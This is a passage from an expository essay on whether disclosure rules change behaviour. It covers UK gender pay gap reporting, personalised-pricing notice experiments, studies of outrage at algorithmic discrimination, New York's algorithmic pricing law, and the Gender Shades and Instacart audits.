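Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, compared firms just above the 250-employee threshold with firms just below it from 2013 to 2021. They sorted firms by size in 2015, before the government began consulting on the law, in case some later shrank to avoid it. They also followed the same people within the same firms, so that changes in staff would not distort the result.

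Before the law, women in the firms it would cover earned about 16% less per hour than men. Reporting reduced that gap by 19%, or about three percentage points. The gap narrowed entirely because men's pay was 2.9% lower than it would otherwise have been. Blundell and colleagues found no significant effect on women's pay.

Men's pay grew more slowly, but it was not cut. The invented figures below illustrate this for a firm where everyone's pay would otherwise have risen by 5%.

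| | Before the law | Later, without reporting | Later, with reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's hourly pay | £20.00 | £21.00 | £20.39 |
| Women's hourly pay | £16.80 | £17.64 | £17.64 |
| Gap | 16% | 16% | 13.5% |

The firm can announce a narrower pay gap while saving 61p for every hour a man works, and women earn what they would have earned anyway. Someone who wants equal treatment might call this progress, but someone who wants women to earn more would not. Readers can tell how the gap narrowed only if the employer publishes men's and women's average pay in pounds each year, as well as the percentage gap. Approving fewer people from the favoured group improves an impact ratio in the same way, so the ratio should come with both selection rates and the previous year's figures.

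#### What job seekers did

These results give little evidence that job seekers acted on the pay gap figures. Blundell, in *UK gender pay gap reporting*, writes that female workers strongly dislike employers with large gaps, and suggests that companies felt compelled to change to attract and keep them. The later joint study, however, found no overall effect on hiring or on women's share of new recruits. Women seemed more likely to leave firms that had to report, but this result failed some of the researchers' checks.

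Some women may have avoided firms with large pay gaps while those firms tried harder to recruit women into better-paid jobs, and the two responses could have cancelled out. There are weak signs that the firms did try harder. Blundell and colleagues also note that there is no direct evidence that these firms' employees looked up the figures.

#### What employers did

Employers clearly changed what they paid, and publicity is a plausible reason. Newspapers named the firms with the largest gaps, and Google searches for "gender pay gap" rose sharply around the first deadline. In YouGov surveys from 2018 and 2019, firms with larger gaps had worse reputations among women and among workers generally. Firms that had spent more on advertising before the law, and so presumably cared more about their image, seem to have narrowed their gaps most. Blundell and colleagues call this evidence suggestive,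 since heavy advertisers may differ from other firms in many ways.

Results from other countries are mixed on whether pay figures must be public to narrow the gender pay gap. An Austrian law that required firms to give the figures only to their own staff had no detectable effect on the gap, which fits the idea that publicity matters. Denmark also kept the figures inside the firm, yet men's pay growth slowed. Publicity may therefore strengthen the effect of disclosure without being necessary for it.

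The 19% reduction is for firms with 200 to 300 employees, and a bank with 50,000 might react differently. It also covers only people who stayed with the same employer. When Blundell and colleagues included the effects of people joining and leaving, the reduction was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

The public would not have seen the improvement either. Across all the firms that reported, the average median gap was 12% in the first year and stayed between 12% and 13% afterwards. Someone who checked the government website every spring could reasonably have concluded that nothing was happening. The effect appears only when these firms are compared with similar firms that did not have to report. A lawmaker who wants to know whether a disclosure rule works should therefore apply it to only some organisations at first, and collect the same data from the others.

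### Timing, format and alternatives

Timing has the best support among the conditions that might lead people to act. Parents in Charlotte could already find test scores online, but many more of them chose another school when the scores arrived with the school choice form. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a conference paper on a project with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, reports a similar result for restaurants. Adding hygiene scores to Yelp, which people were already using to decide where to eat, reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others.

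The evidence for simple formats is more mixed. Hastings and Weinstein's one-page sheet ranked schools by score and left out irrelevant ones, but it had no additional effect on parents who already received the three-page alphabetical list. Both were far simpler than the 100-page guide, so simplification may help a great deal at first and then hardly at all. Yelp had more success with a warning shown only for restaurants with poor scores. The warning reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to receive a second.

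A simple format doesn't fix an unreliable measurement either. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, found that New York's inspectors differed so much that the city's letter grades were unreliable.

The evidence that people need real alternatives comes mainly from school distances in Charlotte. The Los Angeles restaurant grades are consistent with it, since a diner who dislikes a B can usually find an A nearby. Pay reporting fits less well, because employers changed their behavior although few job seekers visibly changed theirs. The three conditions seem to predict whether readers will switch, while the response of the organization disclosing the information may depend more on whether it fears bad publicity.

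A designer can use the Charlotte results for a first forecast. Perhaps five to seven applicants in 100 would go elsewhere if a jobs website showed each employer's impact ratio next to the "apply" button and similar jobs were available. The forecast should be lower if the ratio appears only on the employer's own website. It should be zero for the tenant, who has no other housing authority to apply to. None of these studies measured how many people in her position would complain.

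### Who gains from a disclosure

Better-off people might use disclosures more and so gain more from them. The shoppers who opened software licences, for example, tended to be richer. But evidence from Charlotte partly contradicts this. Low-income parents there had seemed to care less about test scores when choosing schools. In a companion study that Hastings and Weinstein describe, the one-page sheet doubled the weight that parents gave to scores and effectively closed the gap between richer and poorer families. Low-income parents may have seemed indifferent largely because the scores were hard to find.

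In 2004 African American parents were also more likely than others to respond to the list. But among those who responded, African American families and families receiving lunch subsidies chose lower-scoring schools than the rest. Hastings and Weinstein suggest that African American parents may have had to weigh a school's scores against its racial composition. Almost 90% of the families in this part of the study received lunch subsidies, so it can't show how wealthy parents would have responded.

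It is still unclear how calorie labels affect people of low socioeconomic status. Of the 25 studies in the Cochrane review, 18 took place in better-off populations, and only one was limited to people of low socioeconomic status.

Who benefits also depends on who responds. If a restaurant cleans its kitchen because of a bad grade, every customer benefits, including those who never saw the grade. If customers move to cleaner restaurants instead, the benefit goes to people who read the grades and can afford the alternatives. In Charlotte, about two-thirds of schools had more applicants than places in the years after the choice plan began, so a parent who used the list well might take a place that another child would have had. The district reduced this problem by giving some priority to poorer or lower-scoring pupils.

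Wealthier families can also benefit more from public information. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which published school grades temporarily affected house prices, which favours families who can afford to move. Political responses may be unequal too. Hastings and Weinstein mention related research in which white parents who lost the school lottery became significantly more likely to vote in school board elections.

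A designer can reduce the advantage of people with more time and education by sending the information to everyone with the form or decision letter, as Charlotte did, instead of waiting for them to look it up. The designer should also measure the response separately for the people the disclosure is supposed to help, because an overall response of 5% could mean 8% among the better-off half of readers and 2% among the other half.

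## Predicting how people respond to an unfair algorithm

None of the older disclosures involved an algorithm, so they are only indirect evidence of what people will do about an unfair one. Newer experiments test this more directly. A designer can interpret them more easily by separating the response into three steps, which are noticing the disclosure, judging what it reveals and acting on that judgement. People often stop after one or two.

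Most studies ask people to imagine a situation and say how angry they would be, or whether they would still buy. Only a few observe what people do with real money. Students claimed to read contracts far more often than shoppers opened them, and people probably also overstate how strongly they would react to an unfair algorithm.

### Calling a practice unfair and paying anyway

Personalised pricing means charging people different prices for the same item on the basis of their personal data. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, commissioned Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI) to test whether an online notice makes shoppers aware of the practice or changes what they buy. Julienne, Barjaková and colleagues (2021) summarise the experiment in *Online disclosures fail to make consumers aware of personalised pricing*. The researchers ran it in Dublin in October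 2019 and in Santiago, Chile, in March 2020, with a representative sample of 210 adults each time.

Participants first did a task that revealed personal information related to how much they might be willing to pay. They then shopped in a simulated online store, where some of the purchases were real. Two retailers sold equivalent items in separate browser tabs, and one of them raised or lowered some of its prices for each participant. The researchers randomly divided people into three groups:

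- one group saw repeated notices that the retailer had used their personal data to calculate the prices;
- one group saw the same notices with a warning that the prices might be higher or lower than other people's;
- one group saw no notice.

Few people remembered a notice afterwards: between 6% and 38% in Dublin and between 4% and 15% in Santiago, depending on the wording and on how strictly the researchers defined remembering. Most participants never realised that the prices were personalised. The notices had no detectable effect on purchases. When the personalising retailer had raised its price, participants paid 2% more on average than they would have paid in the other tab, and neither notice reduced that difference.

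Yet participants overwhelmingly called personalised pricing unfair when the researchers described it to them, even when it lowered the price. Two-thirds of those in Dublin and just over half in Santiago thought it should not be allowed. A designer who had only surveyed their opinions would have expected the notices to drive many of them to the other retailer.

With about 70 people per group in each city, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The abstract of the OECD's *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers* rightly reports only that the results do not confirm a significant effect on purchases. Some participants may also have thought that 2% wasn't worth the trouble. But the alternative was only one click away. If a notice doesn't get people to switch when it's that easy, a designer shouldn't count on it to get them to change banks or employers,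 which is much harder.

### Why an algorithm causes less outrage than a person

People might try harder if they were angry about discrimination than if they were slightly overcharged. But people seem less angry when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does.

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this in eight studies, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In a typical one, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women although many had applied. An audit had traced the problem to the first stage of hiring, where women received lower ratings than men. Half read that an algorithm had produced the ratings, and half read that a human resources specialist had.

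| Average rating, from 0 to 100 | Algorithm | Person | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| How discriminatory the ratings were | 80 | 89 | 0.41 |
| How prejudiced the algorithm or person was | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 | 0.61 |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of people's answers. An effect size of 0.42 means that if you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had read about the human would be angrier about 62% of the time. The effect is real but modest, and many people are furious at algorithms too.

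The difference in outrage wasn't significant among the first 240 participants, so the researchers recruited more until they had about 800. Adding participants after seeing the results can produce false positives, but five further studies covering race, age and gender discrimination all found less outrage at the algorithm, with effect sizes from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest and most representative sample, about 1,500 people in the UK, and is probably the best guide for a disclosure aimed at the general public.

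Bigman and colleagues think people are less angry at an algorithm than at a person because they don't see the algorithm as prejudiced. When the researchers controlled for how prejudiced participants thought the algorithm or person was, the difference in outrage disappeared. A later study tested this explanation by changing who had written the software. When participants read that the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, they were about as outraged at the algorithm as at a human (5.83 and 5.85 on a seven-point scale). When the company was known for treating women well, outrage fell to 4.96, although the algorithm had treated female applicants the same way.

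Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI were, if anything, less outraged by the algorithm. Describing the algorithm as humanlike led people to think it was more prejudiced, but didn't make them more outraged.

The result on liability needs careful interpretation because the researchers asked male participants about a lawsuit for intentional discrimination, which requires proof of intent. Participants who doubted that an algorithm could intend anything may just have applied that rule correctly. American employment law also covers practices that unintentionally exclude a group, and the impact ratio is mainly evidence of this kind of exclusion. The study can't show whether people would also excuse the company in such a case.

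A company can't necessarily escape blame by using an algorithm. In another of the studies, before participants heard about any discrimination, they were angrier at a company that screened applicants by algorithm than at one that used a person (24 out of 100, compared with 11). Learning of the discrimination then increased their anger at the company with the algorithm by less, and the two companies ended up at 65 and 60, not a significant difference. But when participants rated two discriminating companies side by side, they judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly (54, compared with 60).

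All eight studies used imaginary cases and mostly asked bystanders. None recorded whether anyone complained. In the British sample, the gap was clear among men but only borderline among women, whom the algorithm had treated worse. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, but it is a reason not to apply the results directly to the tenant, who has lost a home.

They do suggest a simple improvement to her letter. "A computer program ranked your application" leaves out the people who bought the program and decided what it should count. The agency could write "The housing department chose the rules that this program uses" and name the official in charge. This is more accurate and gives her someone to complain to. No one has tested whether it would also restore the missing outrage.

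Companies have the opposite incentive. In 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. He said a customer service representative told him, "I swear we're not discriminating; it's just the algorithm." New York's financial regulator later found that Apple's banking partner had not discriminated by sex. The incident helped inspire a 2024 study by Duani, Barasch and Morwitz, described in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination*. The researchers asked more than 350 people to imagine shopping for insurance and learning that prices depended on traits such as age and gender. People who read that an algorithm set the prices thought the prices were fairer and said they were more likely to buy than people who read that a sales manager set them.

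The tolerance didn't extend to prices that vary with time and demand, such as taxi fares at busy hours, or to discounts for disadvantaged customers. Since nobody bought insurance, the study shows only what people expect they would do.

### Whether people object to a bias in their favour

Readers also have to decide whether a difference between groups is unfair, and they disagree most about attempts to correct one. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,193 people in total, one about choosing job applicants to interview and the other about releasing defendants on bail. Participants read about an algorithm that treated equally qualified people alike (fair), one that gave priority to members of historically disadvantaged groups (affirmative), one that gave priority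 to historically favoured groups (discriminatory), or one whose treatment of groups the researchers did not describe.

People of all political leanings, races and genders liked the fair algorithm and condemned the discriminatory one. They disagreed about the affirmative one. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the fair algorithm, while conservatives thought it was as unfair as the discriminatory one. In bail decisions, minorities favoured it and the dominant racial group opposed it.

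The researchers deliberately didn't name the groups, and participants had different ideas about who, if anyone, was disadvantaged. Some participants first read an explanation of how the system had historically treated some groups worse, but this had no effect on their views of the affirmative algorithm. An employer that adjusts its software to raise an impact ratio, and says so, should expect complaints from people who see the adjustment itself as discrimination, and explaining the history in the disclosure probably won't prevent them.

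Self-interest could divide readers further. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and less fair when it made more errors for some groups than for others. They reported that the first effect was larger, so a favourable result could outweigh knowing that an algorithm was biased. In *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings*, Utz (2024) argues that such studies show only that outcomes matter, because participants never had to choose between their own advantage and fairness to others.

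Utz tested this in two online experiments. In the first, 594 people imagined applying for a large bank loan and saw how often the bank's algorithm mistakenly approved people who couldn't repay. In one version, the rate was almost the same for women and men. In another, it was 10.8% for men and 6.2% for women, so the algorithm was more generous to men. In the third, the algorithm favored married people over single people to the same degree. For the second experiment, with 399 people, Utz dropped the marriage version and widened the gender gap to 12.8% for men and 4.2% for women.

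Men saw the bias in their own favour about as clearly as women did. On a seven-point scale of how far the algorithm disadvantaged some groups, men rated the version that favoured men 5.20 in the first experiment, and women rated it 5.06. They differed more over the unbiased algorithm, which women rated 5.00 and men 4.49. The women may have assumed from experience that a bank's algorithm would work against them. When the algorithm favoured married people, single people didn't judge it significantly more harshly than married people did.

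But recognising the bias had little effect on whether people thought the algorithm should be allowed to make loan decisions. In the second experiment, acceptance was 3.59 out of 7 for the unbiased version and 3.37 for the biased one, a difference that could easily be chance. This was true of women as well as men, so self-interest doesn't explain it. People seem to have disliked algorithms deciding on loans whether or not the results were equal.

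Many participants had also misread the figures. When the first experiment's algorithm favoured men, only 47% identified men as the favoured group, and 29% thought it favoured women. This is partly because of how understanding was measured, since a loan that someone can't repay may not benefit them. In the second experiment, which had a wider gap and fewer figures, 77% answered correctly. Among the people who had understood, the biased algorithm was significantly less acceptable (3.18, compared with 3.62). Utz hadn't planned this analysis, and people who read carefully may differ in other ways. Still, the result gives designers a reason to make sure that readers can tell who benefits before concluding that readers don't care about unfairness.

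### When people know how to respond

The ESRI participants learned that a retailer used their data, but not what they could do about it. In *Bargaining with Algorithms*, Porat (2024) tested people who could influence the price and had money at stake. In each of up to four rounds, participants received $10 and could use some of it to buy a $10 Walmart gift card. An algorithm offered the card at $7 in the first round, then added $1 after each purchase and subtracted $1 after each refusal. One in ten participants received the result of a randomly chosen round, so participants had reason to treat every round as real.

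Suppose someone values the card at $8. If she buys whenever the price is below $8, she pays $7 in the first and third rounds and refuses at $8 in the other two, for a total gain of $2. If she instead refuses at $7 and then at $6, even though both prices are below $8, her refusals bring the price down to $5. She can then buy at $5 and again at $6, for a total gain of $5.

All participants knew that an algorithm set the prices, but most had to work out the pattern for themselves. Even so, some tried to lower the next price by passing up cards they would otherwise have bought. Porat told three groups that their decisions could change later prices. In these groups, the strategic refusals were more pronounced and the statistical evidence for them was stronger. There was also stronger evidence that people sometimes refused a card priced below what it was worth to them, and so lost a worthwhile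 purchase by bargaining this way.

Two of these groups could also control their data, either by preventing its collection or by deleting it afterwards. Participants tended to hide their purchases, which would have raised the price if recorded, and to let the algorithm record their refusals.

Porat's disclosure probably worked better than the ESRI notices for several reasons. Participants read it in the instructions, where it was hard to miss. It linked something they could do to a result they wanted, and they could try again a minute later. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what people do once they notice and understand a disclosure, but it doesn't show how many ordinary shoppers would notice and understand one.

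Bargaining also differs from the public pressure that advocates of transparency hope for, because each participant got a better price for herself and left the algorithm unchanged. A parent who needs groceries tonight can't refuse them twice to get a lower price, and the tenant can't practise on several flats.

### New York's pricing notice

New York State has been running a version of the ESRI experiment on real shoppers since 10 November 2025, when its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect. As Nguyen (2025) explains in *How to Test New York's Algorithmic Pricing Law*, a business that sets prices by algorithm from a customer's personal data must display this sentence:

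> THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA.

Companies including DoorDash, Uber and Uber Eats have reportedly shown the disclosure required by New York's algorithmic pricing law. The law doesn't cover insurance and some other financial products, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025).

The sentence is short and appears when people are choosing, which the evidence from Charlotte's schools supports. But it omits nearly everything a shopper would need to respond. She can't tell whether her price is higher or lower than other people's, which data the company used or how to get a different price. The law also forbids companies to set different prices by race, gender and other protected characteristics, but she can't tell from the notice whether the company has complied. And the wording attributes the price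 to an algorithm without mentioning the company, which could make people more forgiving, judging by the studies of outrage and insurance.

Critics on both sides object to the missing information. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argues that the label will cause general distrust, because even a shopper who sees a good price will wonder what she is missing. The National Retail Federation sued in July 2025, claiming that the law forced its members to publish a misleading opinion. A federal court dismissed the case that October, ruling that the statement was factual, and the federation appealed.

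EPIC's *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026) defends the law in that appeal, arguing that shoppers who see the notice may shop around. It compares the notice to calorie counts on menus. The comparison may help in court, but it suggests that the notice would have only a small effect, since calorie labels cut the calories in a typical order by less than 2%.

Nguyen suggests requiring companies to disclose the data they use and the range and average of the prices they have offered over the past six months. A notice for a taxi ride could read: "We set this price, $24, using your location and past trips. Other customers paid between $17 and $25 for this ride in the past six months, and $20 on average." A passenger who reads this knows that her price is near the top of the range and might open another app. Companies would object to revealing so much to competitors,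 and someone would have to define "this ride", but these problems seem manageable.

#### What is known about shoppers

The polls from 2026 measure opinions and intentions. GBAO (2026), a polling firm, surveyed 600 registered voters in New York that April for a grocery workers' union. The union was campaigning against surveillance pricing, another name for personalised pricing. In the survey, 54% said they would be less likely to shop at a store that used the technologies the union wanted to ban, 4% said more likely and 36% said it would make no difference. American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Unveils New Focus Group Research* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants knew little about surveillance pricing at first and objected as soon as someone explained it. Both sponsors wanted restrictions, and the way the questions described the practice may have affected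 the results.

Even if the 54% is accurate, it describes people who have just heard about the technology from a pollster. We can roughly correct for this with the ESRI recall rates. If 38% of shoppers noticed the sentence and 54% of those became less likely to buy, about 21% of all shoppers would be affected. With Santiago's best rate of 15%, the figure would be 8%. Both are upper estimates, because people who say they are "less likely" to shop somewhere often keep shopping there, and the notices in the ESRI experiment did not measurably change behaviour.

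Sales records would give a better answer. Researchers could compare orders on the same delivery app in New York and in a neighbouring state with no such rule, before and after 10 November 2025. If New Yorkers began abandoning more orders when the notice appeared, and their neighbours didn't, the notice would be the most likely cause. The companies already hold this data but have little reason to publish it. Nguyen proposes surveys and focus groups to find out whether shoppers see and understand the notices, which would help explain the results of the comparison.

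#### From notices to bans

Shoppers who want to do more than leave have few options. They can't sue under the law. According to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Imposes New Disclosure Requirements on Businesses* (2026), the state's attorney general must first send an offending company a letter and give it time to comply. After that, the penalty is up to $1,000 per violation. The attorney general has asked the public to report companies that fail to display the notice. But a shopper who sees the notice and thinks the price is unfair has no violation to report, unless she suspects that the price depends on her race or another protected characteristic.

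The attorney general has relied on an outside investigation as well as complaints. According to Duane Morris' *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026), her office wrote to the grocery delivery company Instacart in January 2026 to ask about large price differences between shoppers that the investigation had reported.

Lawmakers have since moved towards banning surveillance pricing. On 12 November 2026 the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 to ban it, as Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. The state legislature had passed its own restrictions in June, but the governor had still not signed them. Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey already had bans.

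This could be the response supporters of disclosure hoped for, with voters demanding more once they knew what was happening. In GBAO's poll, 40% said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured a ban, and 16% less likely. But the notice may have contributed little to this response. Groundwork Collaborative's *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026) links the surge of bills to the Instacart investigation, which the group helped to conduct. It counted at least 40 bills in 24 states in 2026, and most of those states had never required a notice.

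### When people cannot leave

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a bad service: exit (leaving) and voice (objecting). A shopper can use either, but with many of the most important algorithms, exit is impossible or does no good.

Someone who depends on welfare payments can't claim them from another provider. If she withdraws her claim to avoid the algorithm, she loses the income and the agency saves money. A resident whose neighbourhood appears on a police forecast can't choose another police force without moving house. A borrower can switch banks, but lenders choose which credit scores to buy, and the next bank will often consult the same records.

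In these cases a disclosure has to work through voice, which asks more of people than closing a browser tab. To object effectively, a welfare claimant needs:

- to know that an algorithm affected her own case, and how;
- some evidence that the result is wrong or unfair;
- a person to address who has the power to change the decision or the system;
- enough time before a deadline or a missed rent payment;
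- confidence that complaining won't count against her;
- a way to find other people with the same problem.

The last of these is important because officials can settle one claimant's appeal without changing the system. Claimants receive their letters on different days and don't know one another, so each may think her case is an isolated mistake.

British school pupils were in a much better position in August 2020. The pandemic had cancelled their exams, and officials used an algorithm to help decide their grades. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) recounts that the algorithm tended to lower the grades teachers had assigned to state school pupils, and was more likely to raise those of private school pupils. Days of angry protest followed, with the slogan that became the paper's title. The government soon abandoned the algorithm's grades.

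People can evidently be strongly outraged by an algorithm when they have lost something themselves. The pupils also had advantages that few welfare claimants share. They all got their results on the same morning, they had their teachers' judgement to compare them with, and their university places depended on a quick answer. They knew which ministers were responsible, and their parents could vote. They could see the pattern in the results, so they didn't need a technical account of the algorithm.

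An agency can recreate some of these conditions. It can put the claimant's result and the main reasons for it in her letter, accept complaints from groups as well as individuals, and give the contact details of an advice organisation that sees many cases. It can also commit in advance to reviewing the system if, say, 20 people make the same complaint, because officials could otherwise keep treating each complaint as an isolated case.

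The designer will still want to know how many people will complain, which none of the experiments on algorithms measured. The agency could find out with a pilot, adding the notice to a random half of its decision letters and counting the questions, complaints and appeals from each half over three months, broken down by group. If 1% of people normally complain, it would need about 2,300 letters in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. A large welfare agency probably sends that many in a week.

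### Notice without options

Some critics think a notice people can't act on is worse than useless. The communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow use the term "digital resignation" for what happens when people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They argue that resignation is a reasonable reaction to people's situation, and that companies encourage it. On this view, a shopper who sees New York's sentence on every order might learn mainly that the practice is everywhere and that objecting is pointless.

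Lin makes a related criticism in *Surveillance Pricing*, writing that the New York law leaves the consumer "informed but unprotected". Lin argues that the law makes shoppers responsible for working out how their data affects the price, while companies can keep collecting the data and charging what they like.

The evidence for resignation is suggestive. EPIC cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 67% of Americans said they understood little or nothing about what companies did with their data, up from 59% in 2019. Years of privacy notices evidently hadn't solved the problem, but the question was about understanding, and people can be confused without having given up.

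Other findings suggest that people aren't resigned about everything. Most of the ESRI participants who did nothing about their own prices still wanted the practice banned, as do many American voters. People may have given up on protecting themselves one purchase at a time but still expect the government to protect them. Porat's participants also actively used control over their data when they had it, so much of what looks like apathy may be a sensible response to having no useful option.

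An agency cannot easily tell resigned people from satisfied people, because both stay silent. A short follow-up survey of people who received the notice can help to distinguish them, provided it asks what they remember before it explains anything.

| Why someone stays silent | What she says in the survey | What the agency should change |
|---|---|---|
| She didn't notice | She can't recall that a program was involved | The position and wording of the notice |
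| She misread the figures | She names the wrong group as worse off | The way it presents the figures |
| She accepts the result | She identifies the gap and thinks it justified | Possibly nothing |
| She has given up | She thinks it unfair but expects a complaint to achieve nothing | The options it offers and how it handles complaints |

The agency could also test the argument about resignation. It would send some people the notice alone, others the notice with a real option, such as a review by a member of staff within ten days, and others no notice, then ask all three groups whether they think complaining is worthwhile. If fewer people say yes after receiving the notice alone than after receiving no notice, Draper and Turow's worry applies, and the agency should withhold the notice until it can offer a real option with it.

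## Deciding who should read on the public's behalf

An agency whose notices get no response could still face real scrutiny if a few capable people read its register and can embarrass it. These intermediaries, who find and interpret information for others, include journalists, researchers and campaign groups. Software can now do some of the same work. A reporter can spend a week on figures that the tenant would have to fit in after work, and can then tell thousands of people about them.

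### What makes an audience critical

Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that opening up a system doesn't make anyone accountable until a critical audience takes an interest in the system. They draw partly on fieldwork on eight models used by governments and analysts. Their most difficult example for supporters of openness is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. Its developers made it open source so that anyone could examine it, then noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people had become less inclined to dispute the results. People seem to have trusted the model because it was called open source, without checking it themselves.

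This is only the developers' impression, and nobody counted the challenges before and after. But a register could easily have the same effect. An official who answers every question with "it's all in the register" may discourage the discussion it was meant to encourage.

Kemper and Kolkman say that whether openness does any good depends partly on the audience's expertise and willingness, and they want the audience to be unbiased as well. Expertise and independence can conflict. When the British government wanted an outside review of Pensim2, its pensions model, one of the reviewers was the US Congressional Budget Office. The office used the same type of model, which made it well qualified but also unlikely to ask whether that type of model was a good idea. Even insiders may lack the expertise. One of Pensim2's developers admitted having no idea how colleagues had arrived at some of its numbers.

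The audience also has to repeat its reviews, because developers change their models and a review of one version may not apply to the next.

In the tenant's city, these qualities probably belong to different people. A university statistician could calculate the impact ratio in a minute but has no particular reason to look at housing, while the tenants' association has a strong interest in housing but may have no statistician. An agency that wants a critical audience may have to introduce them to each other.

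### Gender Shades

The best-documented success began when Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, tried several companies' face-analysis products. According to the lab's *Gender Shades*, some didn't detect her face at all and others labelled it male.

No published figures showed whether this was bad luck or a pattern. The photo collections that researchers normally used for such tests were little help, because *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection, with photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. MIT Media Lab says they chose these countries for the gender balance of their parliaments. A dermatologist helped classify the skin types. They then submitted the photos to products from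 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, as an ordinary software developer would, and checked whether each product identified the person's gender correctly.

The worst product misclassified more than one in three darker-skinned women, on a task where random guessing would be right half the time. The best product made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

The researchers sent the results to the companies on 19 December 2017, without saying which company was which. The New York Times reported the results, naming the companies, on 9 February 2018. Telling the companies first copied a practice from computer security, in which researchers report a flaw privately and allow time for a repair before telling the public.

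*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | In the first audit? | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
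| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three audited companies released new versions within seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women, the group they had served worst, fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

Since nobody had tested Kairos and Amazon in 2017, they might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. A later test makes this less likely. In October 2019, for *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested three companies on a new set of celebrity photos. Amazon, which the follow-up had by then named, had a gap of 0.5 points on the same task, down from 31.4. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had named, had a gap of 19.1 points. The Amazon figures aren't strictly comparable because the photos were different, but the change of photos is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

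Without the second audit, the public would have had only IBM's own error rate for its new version, which the first audit could not have checked. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%.

The pressure on the companies came from press coverage and from the embarrassment of appearing in a table beside their competitors. There is little sign that customers drove any of this. Civil liberties groups and members of Congress later cited the audit in letters about police use of the technology. In June 2020, amid mass protests for racial equality, IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon said they would stop selling the technology to the police, at least temporarily. The protests probably determined when the companies acted, though the audit had supplied some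 of the arguments.

### The Instacart price test

A shopper on Instacart, the American grocery delivery app, sees one price for a box of eggs and can't tell what price other shoppers see. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) describes how three organisations overcame this problem in September 2025. Groundwork, a think tank, worked with Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and has more than six million members, and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organisation.

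The researchers held five test sessions, each for a different store. Four were hour-long video calls and one was in a conference room. Everyone in a session opened Instacart at the same time, chose the same store, put the same 18 to 20 items in the basket and sent in screenshots. The researchers could use only 193 of the 437 participants' submissions. Others had picked the wrong size of cereal box or the wrong branch of Target, or had trouble with the screenshots. This happened even though the participants were fairly skilled with computers and had researchers guiding them throughout, which gives some idea of how much labour it can take to answer a simple question.

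Almost three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for those items averaged 13% more than the lowest. A dozen eggs from one Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on who was looking. Prices for whole baskets differed by about 7%.

Groundwork multiplied this 7% by a household's yearly grocery bill and got about $1,200. But the 7% is roughly the difference between the cheapest and most expensive baskets at each store. A household would pay $1,200 more a year than another only if it was always in the most expensive group and the other was always in the cheapest. Nobody followed shoppers for long enough to know whether this happened to anyone.

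The researchers also checked whether prices depended on shoppers' age, race, gender or income, and found only small differences that could easily be due to chance. Instacart said it had assigned people to prices at random. With 193 volunteers spread over five stores, the test could have missed a modest bias. Still, the obvious reading is that these were experiments on everyone rather than attempts to charge particular people more because of their data.

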